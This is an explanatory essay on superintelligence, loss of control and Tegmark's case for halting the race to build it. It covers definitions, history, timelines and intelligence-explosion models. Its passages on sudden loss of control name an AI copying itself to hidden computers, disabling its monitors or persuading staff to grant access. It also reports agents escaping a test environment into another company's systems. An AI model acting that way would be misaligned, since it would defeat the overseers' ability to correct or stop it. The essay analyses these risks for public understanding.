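# Superintelligence, loss of control and the race to build it

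## What superintelligence and loss of control mean, and how the argument runs

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. No such system exists yet, but several large companies, including OpenAI and Meta, are trying to build one. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argues that they are on course to build a machine nobody will be able to control. He leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit he co-founded to reduce large-scale risks from advanced technology, and is one of the most visible advocates of stopping before such a machine is built.

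He argues that machines may soon surpass people, that nobody knows how to keep such machines in check, and that companies are racing each other while governments do not make them wait. Other researchers accept some of these claims and dispute the rest. Part of the disagreement is over terms, because "superintelligence" and "loss of control" each have several quite different meanings.

### The terms

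The definition of superintelligence above comes from a Future of Life Institute petition against building it. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* also gives an older definition from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in the 1960s described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. The phrase "all humans" can mean each person individually or everyone together. Good's machine has to beat the best chemist at chemistry and the best negotiator at negotiating. Tegmark gave CBS News a much stronger example, a cluster of AIs smarter than all eight billion people combined. He said this would certainly count as superintelligence, but the example doesn't establish the minimum required.

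The difference between the two definitions matters because a machine that beats any one person might still lose to a state with an army, laboratories and a million specialists. It is therefore easier to build and easier to contain than a machine that could beat a state. Anyone who shows that the weaker machine is near, and then reasons about what the stronger one could do, has switched definitions. Software blurs the distinction, though, because a company that owns one system at the level of the best individuals can run thousands of copies, which can divide up work much as a state's specialists do.

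The phrase "essentially all cognitive tasks" is also demanding. Late in 2026 Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's superintelligence laboratories, declared that superintelligence was arriving, citing a proposed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. Levent Alpöge had developed the proof with help from Anthropic's model Claude, and mathematicians had not yet fully accepted it. In LaPresse's *La superintelligenza sta arrivando, ma siamo davvero pronti?* (2026), Francesco Branda, a researcher at Rome's Campus Bio-Medico University, objects that research has no single scale of difficulty. Finding a drug molecule or forecasting an epidemic takes other skills, such as telling a cause from a correlation or noticing what is wrong with the data. His point holds whether or not the proof is accepted, because a machine could outdo every living mathematician and still fall short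 of superintelligence. A system that falls short could still be dangerous, since superhuman skill at hacking and persuasion might be enough for it to escape anyone's control, even if it had no skill in epidemiology.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence. It means AI that roughly matches people across most cognitive work. In Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches* in July 2026, Tegmark defined it a little more strictly, as AI that can do everything as well as a well-educated human, and said it did not exist yet. He cares about AGI mostly because it might go on to build its own successors. Building AI is itself cognitive work, so a system that matches people at everything matches them at that too. In his illustration, ChatGPT-7 creates ChatGPT-8, which creates ChatGPT-9, all at great speed. Researchers call this process, in which AI systems build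 ever better AI systems, recursive self-improvement. Superintelligence does not by definition require it, since human engineers might build superintelligence themselves. But if each generation builds the next within weeks, overseers have very little time between the last system they can supervise and the first one they cannot.

Alignment means making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its developers or users intend. Control means that people can correct, stop or replace the system, whatever its aims. Each can exist without the other. A prisoner is under control without sharing the warden's aims, and a benevolent dictator may want what his subjects want even though they cannot remove him. The control problem is how to keep a system more capable than its overseers correctable and within limits that people set.

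Avvenire's *L'IA, le regole, il ruolo dei cristiani* (2026), an opinion article in an Italian Catholic daily, loosely defines alignment as a guarantee that an AI always follows human intentions to the letter. This is a very demanding standard. It is also slightly the wrong one, because following words to the letter is a well-known way to miss the intention. For example, if a manager asks a program to reduce the number of customer complaints, it can do so by hiding the complaint form.

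These definitions don't require a system to have malice or any inner life. Today's autonomous agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, with access to code, passwords and outside services. Diego Brasioli writes in *Corsa all'IA* that it is enough for such a system to get the requested result by breaking limits it should have respected. In *Life 3.0*, a 2017 Future of Life Institute podcast about his book of that name, Tegmark called consciousness a red herring for anyone worried about harm, because a person chased by a heat-seeking missile does not care whether it has experiences.

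### Sudden loss, gradual loss, and two other dangers

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace AI systems whose actions shape their future. The definition depends on what people are able to do, so a system that behaves perfectly may still be out of control if nobody could change its behaviour. The effects must also be large enough to shape people's future, so a computer worm that nobody manages to remove from a few thousand old machines does not qualify.

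People can lose control suddenly. In this scenario, a system acts against its overseers by copying itself to computers they do not know about, disabling the software that monitors it, or persuading an employee to give it access. People can stop it up to a certain moment, but not after. Films and most public warnings depict this kind of loss.

Loss of control can also happen gradually, without any system disobeying anybody. A bank lets AI decide on loans because it decides better than the staff, and a ministry lets AI draft its budget because rival ministries already do. Each handover is sensible on its own and easy to reverse at first. After some years, the staff who knew how to do the work have retired, the AI systems mostly interact with each other, and taking the decisions back is more than any single institution can manage. Nobody could say exactly when control was lost. Testing the models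 for disobedience would not reveal the problem, because the models are not faulty.

Misuse differs from loss of control in that the system does what its user intends, and the user intends harm. In the 2017 podcast Tegmark worried about a vengeful ex-boyfriend and a terrorist with access to near-human AI. Better alignment with the user makes misuse worse, if anything, and the remedy is to decide who gets access and which requests the system refuses.

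It is also not loss of control when a few people control an obedient system. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks the companies cannot control even their present systems. But in a September 2026 post quoted by CBS News, he added that if they succeeded, superintelligences would obey "a tiny handful of people", creating the most intense concentration of power in history. Tegmark raised the same issue in 2017 when he asked whose goals the machines should serve, and named Donald Trump, Hillary Clinton and ISIS as candidates to show how little agreement there was.

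Three cases show where the lines fall.

Suppose first that an agent breaks out of its test environment, and its developer notices and shuts it down. Something very like this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was a failure of containment rather than loss of control as defined, because people could still stop the agents. How worrying it is depends on why they could. If the developer's monitoring was sound, a more capable agent might be stopped too. If the developer was lucky, or the agent simply didn't try to resist, a more capable one might not be. Tegmark told Democracy Now! that the incident itself had done no enormous harm and called it a "canary in the coal mine". Treating it as a warning rather than a disaster seems about right.

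People could lose control gradually even if every AI system is aligned with its owner. If obedient AI systems ran an economy that nobody understood, whether people had lost control would depend on whether they could still change course. A country couldn't switch off its electricity grid for a year without disaster, but people don't consider the grid out of control, because engineers understand it, repair it and replace it piece by piece. The AI economy would be different if no engineer could tell which part to change and every firm that withdrew its own systems went bankrupt. People would then still have the legal right to shut the systems down, but not the practical ability. A real weakness of this concept is that loss of control is a matter of degree, so two observers could look at the same economy and disagree about whether it had happened.

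The last case is a superintelligence loyal to one company. The company's leaders can correct and stop it, so humanity has not lost control to a machine, but everyone else may be just as powerless as if it had. Loss of control and concentration of power call for different remedies, which can conflict. Moving all frontier development into one closely guarded laboratory might reduce the chance of a system escaping, but it would give more power to whoever runs the laboratory. The leaders' control may also be unstable, because if they must rely on the system's own advice to judge whether it is still loyal, they have already given up some of their control over it.

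### The argument in numbered form

With the terms fixed, the argument has five premises.

1. Developers are trying to build superintelligence and may succeed within years.
2. A system far more capable than people will not stay under their control unless somebody has secured that control beforehand.
3. Nobody knows how to secure it.
4. Competition keeps developers from waiting until somebody does.
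5. Governments are not imposing a wait in time.

The argument is supposed to support a factual conclusion, that on the present course people will probably lose control, and a policy conclusion, that development should stop or slow down.

Tegmark's public statements contain all of this, though seldom in order. To support the claim that greater capability brings dominance, he likes to point out that humans are not the ones in the cages at a zoo. The comparison is vivid but incomplete as an argument, because tigers did not design us, train us or choose which of us to keep, as we do with AI systems. A defender of premise 2 has to show that those advantages will not be enough for us to stay in control.

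The premises support the factual conclusion less firmly than they seem to, because premise 1 uses "may" and the conclusion uses "probably". A reader who gives superintelligence one chance in three of arriving on the present course can conclude only that people will probably lose control of it if it arrives. Even when each step is likely, all of them together may not be. Suppose, for illustration, that somebody builds superintelligence with a probability of 0.8, that nobody has secured control by then with a probability of 0.8 given the first step, and that people lose control with a probability of 0.8 given both. The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. With 0.7 at each step, it is about 34%, which is too low for "probably". Somebody can therefore find every premise more likely than not and still reject the conclusion.

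The argument is also missing a step. Nobody now knows how to secure control, but somebody might by the time the first superintelligence is ready. Premises 4 and 5, that no one will wait for the answer, only partly fill this gap, because the answer might come in time anyway. According to the AI Futures Project, the industry is counting on this and believes that developers can work out how to control superintelligent AI "on the fly". The argument therefore needs a further assumption, that research on control will not keep up with research on capability. Self-improving AI might speed up both kinds of research, and if it speeds up control research enough, the argument fails.

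The premises need a different reading for gradual loss of control. Premise 2 would hold if people kept deferring to far more capable AI advisers, managers and negotiators, even if nobody lost a struggle with a machine. Securing control would then take law and institutions as much as engineering, for instance rules on which decisions people must make themselves.

The policy conclusion needs further premises, namely that losing control would be very bad, that a halt or slowdown would work, and that it would do less harm than it prevents. A person can therefore accept the factual conclusion and reject the policy one without contradiction. Some may think that a halt in one country would merely hand the lead to another. President Trump gave a version of this reasoning in July 2026, when he said in remarks broadcast by Democracy Now! that he did not want to restrict American companies and "come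 in second to China". He was not conceding that anyone would lose control, but someone who does concede it could still argue that the more careful developer should be ahead. Others may fear the powers that a government would need to enforce a ban everywhere, or decide that the diseases superintelligence might cure justify the risk.

Tegmark answers the point about China by saying that whoever builds superintelligence first will lose, and so will everyone else. This answer works if all developers are equally unable to control it. But if a careful developer would have a much better chance of keeping control than a careless one, it matters a great deal who builds it first, and the answer fails. The dispute about rivals therefore depends largely on whether "nobody knows how" in premise 3 means that all developers know nothing useful, or that some know more than others but none knows enough.

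The reverse position is just as consistent. Someone who puts the chance of losing control at one in ten rejects the factual conclusion but may still want development to stop because the stakes are high. People insure their houses without expecting a fire. Critics who show only that catastrophe is unlikely have not refuted this position.

Stopping AI development is also different from slowing it. A slowdown helps to the extent that people use the time to work on control or to build institutions that can supervise the resulting systems. In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,100 scientists and senior employees of AI companies asked the US government only to support international efforts to make it possible to "deliberately pace" the most advanced development. Someone could sign that letter and still hope that a slowdown is never needed.

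### From Turing to the pause letter

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, said in a 1951 talk that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that people should then expect the machines to take control at some stage. He offered no mechanism or remedy. Good, who had worked with him as a codebreaker during the war, supplied the mechanism in 1965, arguing that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also design better machines. Impett, in *Prometheus Wired*, quotes Good's best-known sentence, that the first such machine is the last invention humanity need ever make. The second half of the sentence, which is quoted less often, adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good was asking the machine to solve the control problem, which is circular because its overseers would have to trust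 its advice before they could check it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed these remarks into a full theory in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argues that a superintelligent system would be hard to control and might take over the world to achieve its goals, and he examines strategies for preventing this. The book made the risk a subject of serious discussion outside a small circle.

Tegmark's *Life 3.0* came three years later and is much more optimistic than his present reputation suggests. "I'm optimistic that we can create a great future with AI," he said in the Future of Life Institute podcast that accompanied it, though he added that it would not happen automatically. He described a race between the growing power of the technology and the growing wisdom with which people manage it. He reported that leading researchers disagreed about whether superhuman AI would take decades, centuries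 or forever. He was impatient with the question of whether to worry and preferred to ask what people could do now to improve the odds. But he already made the core claim of premise 2, saying that the goals of very powerful systems had to match ours and that humanity had to get this right the first time because it might not get another chance.

His main opponents at the time thought the subject premature. Yann LeCun, a leading machine learning researcher, argued that people could not usefully study safety mechanisms for a superintelligence without knowing what form it would take. Tegmark replied in an interview with IEEE Spectrum that not knowing exactly what will go wrong is no reason to stop thinking about it. LeCun was right that research on an unknown design may turn out to be useless. But if the design becomes known only shortly before the system runs, waiting for it would leave very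 little time for safety research.

The release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022 made the dispute a present concern. Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published on 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The letter referred to AI with "human-competitive" intelligence, a lower bar than superintelligence, and to an "out-of-control race" between laboratories. When Kahn (2023) reported on it for Fortune a week later, it had more than 1,100 signatures, including those of Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Yoshua Bengio also signed, as his institute, Mila, announced in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. By 5 May the letter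 had 27,565 signatures, and the count later passed 31,000.

No pause followed. Six months later, in The Guardian's *AI-focused tech firms locked in ‘race to the bottom’, warns MIT professor* (2023), Tegmark said executives had not halted their work because competition had locked them in a race to the bottom. According to Luna (2026), in *L’intelligenza artificiale è fuori controllo*, an interview with Tegmark for the Italian newspaper Corriere della Sera, Musk launched his own AI company about three months after signing, which fits Tegmark's explanation or a less charitable one.

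Tegmark still called the letter a great success in the same interview. He said people in the field had admitted in private that carrying on was dangerous, but nobody dared to say so openly until the list of famous signatories made it respectable to worry. That may well be true, but the letter's stated aim was a six-month pause, which is a different measure of success.

### How Tegmark's view changed

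*The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, a 2023 essay by Tegmark, already contains most of the present argument. Tegmark compares the threat to an asteroid heading for Earth, which people would presumably try to deflect, and criticizes them for responding to superintelligence with denial, mockery and resignation. He answers three objections: that superintelligence is impossible, that it is far away, and that talking about it distracts from the harm AI already does. The first two dispute premise 1. The third disputes none of the five premises but concerns what deserves attention, and Tegmark replies that superintelligence could make every other problem moot. He also argues that a race between nations to build AGI would benefit only the superintelligence it produced.

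Even so, Tegmark had not given up on superintelligence. He told the Guardian journalist Steve Rose, in a passage reproduced by MIT News, that the optimistic scenario was to develop it responsibly, control it and benefit from it, and that this "could be the greatest empowerment moment in human history". By January 2026 his emphasis had shifted. Key4biz's profile *Max Tegmark, chi è il fisico del MIT che vuole fermare l’AI* describes him as an increasingly firm supporter of a moratorium until there are adequate guarantees of control and safety. He welcomes AI for specific purposes such as medicine and scientific research, but strongly opposes general and increasingly autonomous systems. This puts him on one side of a split among people who work on AI safety, between those who try to make AGI safe and those who would rather nobody built it.

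In the Corriere interview, published at the end of October 2026, Tegmark told Luna that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all broken promises. Tegmark, who was in the Vatican for a closed seminar on AI, compared the situation to a Greek tragedy. In his account, Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each think the technology is so dangerous that they trust none of the other three with it. He said each of them understands this problem but cannot solve it alone, so the rest of the world has to step in and help them. This was a wider appeal than the 2023 letter, which had addressed the laboratories.

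Newsbomb's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη είναι ήδη εκτός ελέγχου*, a Greek account of the interview, also has Tegmark saying that loss of control over AI has already happened. As a claim about machines, this is false on the definition above, and his other statements that year do not fit it either. In September he told CBS News that people would more likely than not lose control over the coming decades if they allowed a completely unfettered race, which makes little sense if they had already lost it. The remark in Newsbomb is much easier to defend as a claim about the race, which none of its participants can stop and no government has stopped. The 2023 letter also used "out-of-control" in that sense. The two claims support each other, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other, and headlines regularly confuse them.

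Tegmark's argument changed mostly in premises 1, 4 and 5 between 2017 and 2026. He still believes that an unaligned superintelligence would be a disaster. In 2017 he thought that there was time, and that research and public discussion might use it well. In 2026 he reported that company leaders mostly expected AGI within about two years, and he no longer expected the companies to hold back on their own. He still refuses to predict the future. He told IEEE Spectrum that he disliked being asked what will happen, and he told Democracy Now! that the question turns people into bystanders eating popcorn, when they should be asking what they want to happen. Nearly all of his gloomiest statements are conditional on the race continuing as it is.

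### How the versions differ

Writers who share Tegmark's alarm disagree mainly about premise 3, so they ask for different things. Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, a fellow physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, hold that the control problem is unsolved, so developers should wait until somebody solves it. A convincing demonstration of control would remove the reason to wait, although they would still have to say what counts as convincing.

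Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that lasting control over a superintelligence is impossible in principle, so more research will not produce it. If he is right, a pause only delays the loss of control, and the only safe policy is never to build one. His claim is much harder to establish than Tegmark's, because he has to rule out methods that nobody has thought of, while Tegmark only needs to show that existing methods fall short.

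Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go further, arguing in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. In a September 2026 conversation with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, printed in Italian in Secondo Piano News' *Perché l'IA è pericolosa?* (2026), Soares said that machines much smarter than people, which nobody really knows how to make, would most likely do as they pleased. Humanity would then die out as a side effect, much as people have wiped out other species without hating them. This claim goes well beyond the factual conclusion. People could lose control and survive under an indifferent or even a kindly system, so the step from lost control to extinction needs its own argument. Soares thinks a global agreement to stop is still possible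 if enough people understand what is at stake.

Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, all eminent computer scientists, think the danger is serious but the problem may be solvable. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell blames the standard way of building AI, in which designers fix an objective and the machine pursues it as well as it can. He proposes machines that remain uncertain about what people want and so have a reason to let people correct them. If that worked for systems far beyond human ability, premise 3 would be false or becoming false.

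Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, puts more of his hope in regulation. In a Guardian interview reported in Libero.it's *L'IA rischia di diventare una nuova Chernobyl*, he said that there was still time to act, but that only a serious effort would work. He wants an authority like the US Food and Drug Administration, which would require companies to submit solid statistical evidence that a model does more good than harm before they release it. He still thinks that AI could bring a wonderful future, but said that without a serious effort it would have been better never to develop it. His scheme would let development continue, one model at a time, wherever the evidence is good enough. It depends on companies being able to get such evidence, as they can for drugs. Whether they can do so for a system more capable than its examiners is close to the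 question that premises 2 and 3 raise, since its release may be hard to undo and it may do harm inside the laboratory before any release.

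## How near superintelligence is

Premise 1 is that developers are trying to build superintelligence and may succeed within years. Hardly anyone disputes that they are trying. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026), the leading companies aim to automate AI research itself and are spending more, relative to the size of the US economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. The paper's 22 authors include Hinton and Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who know such plans first-hand.

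It is hard to say whether superintelligence could be built within years. People who expect it soon argue either that measured trends in AI will continue, or that they will steepen as AI systems do more and more of the research. Either argument could be wrong even if the other is right.

### The measured trends

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon used by METR, a research nonprofit. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and its later updates put the horizon at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026. METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable because its current tasks are too short to separate a very strong model from an even stronger one.

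One can still extend the trend line, with caution. Three months of full-time work is about 500 hours, or five doublings from 16 hours. METR's longer record gives a doubling time of about seven months, and several newer estimates give about four. AI would reach 500-hour tasks in early 2029 at the slower rate and in late 2027 at the faster one. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long AI research projects by mid-2028, between those two dates. But succeeding half the time on a well-defined task is far short of superintelligence, and they also point out that success on benchmarks doesn't always make real work go faster.

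Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for its GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch puts the trend since 2024 at 14 to 15 points a year, so progress was fast but hardly faster than before. No score on the index corresponds to superintelligence, and a one-point gain does not represent a doubling of any quantity, so steady growth in the index could be consistent with considerable acceleration in capabilities or with none.

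The most striking result is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released on 20 November 2026, which Wang cited when he declared that superintelligence was arriving. According to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he published only computer code because a machine-written draft in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages. The code is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The code passed checking the next day. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) explains that the Lean community had to establish that the formal statement matches the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves that statement, and that it does not exploit a bug in the checker.

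That makes the proof about as certain as it can be for now. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute has not yet decided whether to award its million-dollar prize, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human fully understands the argument. Alpöge chose the approach and worked with Claude for months, but he says Claude far outpaced him near the end.

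This is strong evidence that present methods can surpass the best people in at least one very hard field. It is weaker evidence about other fields, because a machine can check an answer in mathematics easily and almost perfectly, whereas a biologist's experiments take weeks and give noisy answers. Chan and colleagues attribute much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding to this kind of automatic feedback, and say the key question is how widely it generalizes.

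### The feedback model

The other argument for a short timeline begins with Good's idea of machines that design better machines. Economists have turned it into a simple formula. Let A stand for the quality of AI software, and suppose that AI systems do all the research. Then

growth rate of A = c × A^e, where e = λ − β.

Here c is a constant that sets the starting pace, λ is the return to research labour, or how strongly progress responds to more researchers, and β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find once researchers have found the easy ones. Better software speeds progress up by acting like a larger research workforce, while harder ideas slow it down. The exponent e shows which effect is stronger.

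Each time A doubles, its growth rate is multiplied by 2^e, so the next doubling takes 1/2^e times as long. Each doubling therefore takes 0.71 times as long as the last if e is 0.5, and 1.41 times as long if e is −0.5.

| Exponent e | Second doubling | Third doubling | Total for three | Total for ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 26 months | 40 months |
| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 36 months | 10 years |
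| −0.5 | 17 months | 24 months | 53 months | 75 years |

With e at 0.5, even infinitely many doublings take only 12 ÷ (1 − 0.707), or about 41 months. Researchers call this an explosion or a singularity. Nobody expects infinite capability, and a formula that predicts it has to break down before then. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted a similar curve to world population and calculated that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed.

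The table also shows why early evidence does little to distinguish the explosive case from the fading one. The first three doublings take only twice as long in the fading case, a difference that an unusually good or bad year could hide. Ten doublings take 40 months in the explosive case and 75 years in the fading one.

The outcome therefore depends on whether e is positive, that is, whether λ/β exceeds 1. Chan and colleagues use estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who put that ratio between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. At such values, and without other bottlenecks, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, so progress that takes a year today would take about five weeks.

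But the estimates rest on limited data, and one of them has a 90% interval from 0.73 to 2.09, which includes values at which progress fades. If the doubling time starts at 4.5 months and β is held at its central estimate of about 1, nine doublings, roughly a 500-fold improvement, take about eight months at the top of the interval and about eight years at the bottom.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that the formula wrongly treats improvement as continuous. A new system has to exist before it can help build the next one, so improvement comes in rounds. If no round can be shorter than some fixed time, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite. In the example with e at 0.5, the fifteenth doubling would have to take less than three days, but the largest training runs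 now take three months or more.

This rules out a singularity, but Ord also shows that growth can still be much faster than exponential, because each round may bring a larger gain than the last. If a three-month round makes a system a hundred times better, its overseers will face a very different system from the one they last examined. Developers might also shorten the rounds by improving an existing model instead of training a new one. Some proposals for a legal waiting period would deliberately lengthen the rounds.

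Ord points out that in most of these models A measures efficiency, so doubling it means running twice as many equally clever researchers on the same chips. He calls this a labour explosion and regards it as a lower bound, since the researchers could also work on making their successors cleverer. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, one company's computers could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of them. The formula doesn't show whether millions of expert AI researchers would soon produce a machine that beats everyone at everything.

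### What chance does to the model, and to oversight

*The Singularity Has a Distribution*, an October 2026 preprint by Li, Gao and colleagues, keeps the formula but lets improvements arrive at random times. Whether an explosion happens in the model still depends on the sign of e, but the date becomes uncertain. With Chan and colleagues' central values and improvements that each double capability, the average time to an explosion is 19 months, and the middle 90% of outcomes range from about 10 to 32 months. When progress comes in steps of 1% instead, that range narrows to 15.5 to 18 months.

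They also ask how soon an observer could tell an explosion from steady exponential growth. They make the task unrealistically easy by assuming that the observer sees every improvement as it arrives and knows both possible growth patterns in advance. If each improvement raises capability by 1%, the observer can decide with a 5% risk of error after about 6.6 months on average, with ten months left. If each improvement doubles capability, deciding takes about 17 months, which leaves less than two. People outside the companies may well do worse, because they see manuscripts and model releases, not the improvements themselves. Waiting for clear evidence of an explosion before acting is therefore a poor plan if progress comes in large jumps.

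Suppose next that a developer moves a growing share of its automated researchers from capability to oversight. Li and colleagues show that this can turn an explosion into ordinary exponential growth, but that oversight can still fail to keep pace. In their example, the share of researchers left on capability shrinks as one over the square root of capability, which is just enough to prevent the explosion. But ideas for oversight get harder to find twice as fast as ideas for capability, and extra researchers help oversight less than they help capability.

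If capability and oversight both start at 1, then by the time capability has grown 100-fold, 90% of the researchers work on oversight, which has grown about 13-fold. By the time capability has grown 10,000-fold, 99% of them work on oversight, but it has grown only 140-fold. The ratio of oversight to capability keeps falling towards zero.

Li and colleagues chose these numbers to prove that oversight can fall behind capability, and other numbers would let it keep up or even pull ahead. They also warn that the ratio of oversight to capability is only an assumed measure of whether oversight is adequate. The example refutes the idea that oversight will be fine as long as capability doesn't grow explosively, but it gives no reason to think that real oversight research has these exponents, which nobody seems to have measured.

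All of these results assume that AI already does all the research and that the exponents stay constant, and they leave out computing power and data. Chan and colleagues report that, on the little evidence available, a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they must. Researchers can already learn a lot from very small experiments, but some ideas that work on a small model may fail on a large one. Researchers can therefore use the mathematical model to decide what to measure and to find bad inferences, but not to predict a date. Li and colleagues say that their figures are not forecasts.

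### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on AI doing AI research. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems' share of Anthropic's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research work that Claude "leads" rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), Claude leads if it completes most of a task end to end from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Anthropic is reporting on its own product, and it used its own models to make the ratings.

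Neither figure measures speed. If a research project consisted of steps that must follow one another, and Claude did 26% of the work instantly, the project would go 1 ÷ (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. To double the pace, Claude would have to do half of the work instantly. Claude also helps with most of the rest, since Anthropic says that it at least collaborates on more than 90% of the company's research, but people still have to decide what to try, wait for experiments and judge the results. Both figures are therefore consistent with Anthropic having found no sustained doubling of its overall pace.

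Chan and colleagues cite *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), an analysis of these feedback loops by Tom Cunningham and his co-authors, for the judgement that productivity gains have not reached the threshold for an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close. In mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 workdays of agent activity for every human workday. This figure measures activity rather than results, so it does not show that the company's workforce has in effect quadrupled. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can solve in hours or days. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

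This is good evidence that no explosion has begun, but much weaker evidence that none will. By the same arithmetic, automating 90% of the work allows a tenfold speed-up and automating 99% allows a hundredfold one, so most of the acceleration comes from automating the last few human steps. Progress could look disappointing for years and then speed up quickly, or it could stay disappointing if AI cannot do those last steps. Chan and colleagues admit they have no data on which tasks will remain hard to automate.

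Developers can also skip a human step altogether. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam has written that he barely looks at raw code any more. A company that stops reading its code will work faster, but the people responsible for its models will know less about what they are building.

### The case that present methods will stall

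LeCun, who thought safety research premature in 2017, has become the best-known critic of language models as a route to human-level intelligence. In September 2026 he called them "not a viable path" to it. One of his arguments is that errors accumulate, because a language model produces its answer piece by piece and each piece has some chance of being wrong. If that chance is one in a thousand and no error can be repaired, an answer of 1,000 pieces has only a 37% chance of being correct (0.999^1000), and much longer answers will almost certainly be wrong.

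LeCun's arithmetic is right, but he assumes that errors go uncorrected, which is no longer true of the best systems. If even one line in a million had contained an uncorrected error, a proof of 17 million lines would almost certainly have been wrong. Claude could write one because Lean rejected the bad steps and Claude could then retry them. LeCun's argument still applies where no such checker exists, which includes most of medicine, politics and management.

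LeCun's deeper argument is that text leaves out too much. Small children learn from sight and touch how objects behave and what their own actions will do, and by his estimate they take in at least as much data in four years as the largest language models are trained on. He wants to build systems that use a "world model" to predict the consequences of actions in abstract terms, and plan with those predictions. He may be right that a machine needs this to run a hospital or repair a roof. But AI research is done on computers, so a system might automate much of it without a good model of the physical world. If it then invented the architecture that LeCun thinks is missing, superintelligence could still come early, even if he is right about the limits of today's methods.

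Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that neural networks do well on cases like those in their training data but fail unpredictably on unfamiliar ones, and that making the networks larger does not fix this. He has long favoured combining them with older, rule-based software.

The steep rise in AI time horizons is weaker evidence that superintelligence is near than it seems, because these horizons measure the length of task a system completes only half the time. Ord has proposed a simple model in which an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task. On that model, a system with a 16-hour horizon at 50% success has a horizon of only about 14 minutes at 99%. Such a system would be too unreliable to run a power station, but research tolerates failure much better, since a laboratory can run an experiment a hundred times and keep the one that works.

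The Riemann proof doesn't fully support either Marcus or his critics. A neural network found the crucial steps, which his critics can claim as a win, but a strict rule-based program made them trustworthy, which is close to what he recommended. OpenAI had more trouble a few weeks earlier. Li and colleagues recount that it released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model and withdrew three of them a day later because of a sign error.

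Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+" because further gains from computing power are becoming more expensive. Much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and learns from its successes. When practice was a tiny part of the training budget, a company could do ten times as much of it for little extra money. Once practice takes up half the budget, another tenfold increase multiplies the whole budget by 5.5. Companies have also improved answers by letting models reason for longer, but they pay for that every time somebody asks a question. Data may run short as well, since Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress.

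This seems the strongest of the three objections, because it doesn't depend on a claim about what neural networks can never do. Trends that depend on steeply rising spending end when the money runs out. Whether the slowdown would last depends again on the feedback loop, since better software gets more out of the same chips. A strong loop might make up for the missing hardware, but if the loop is weak, Ord's slowdown would delay superintelligence by years.

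### Early and late forecasts

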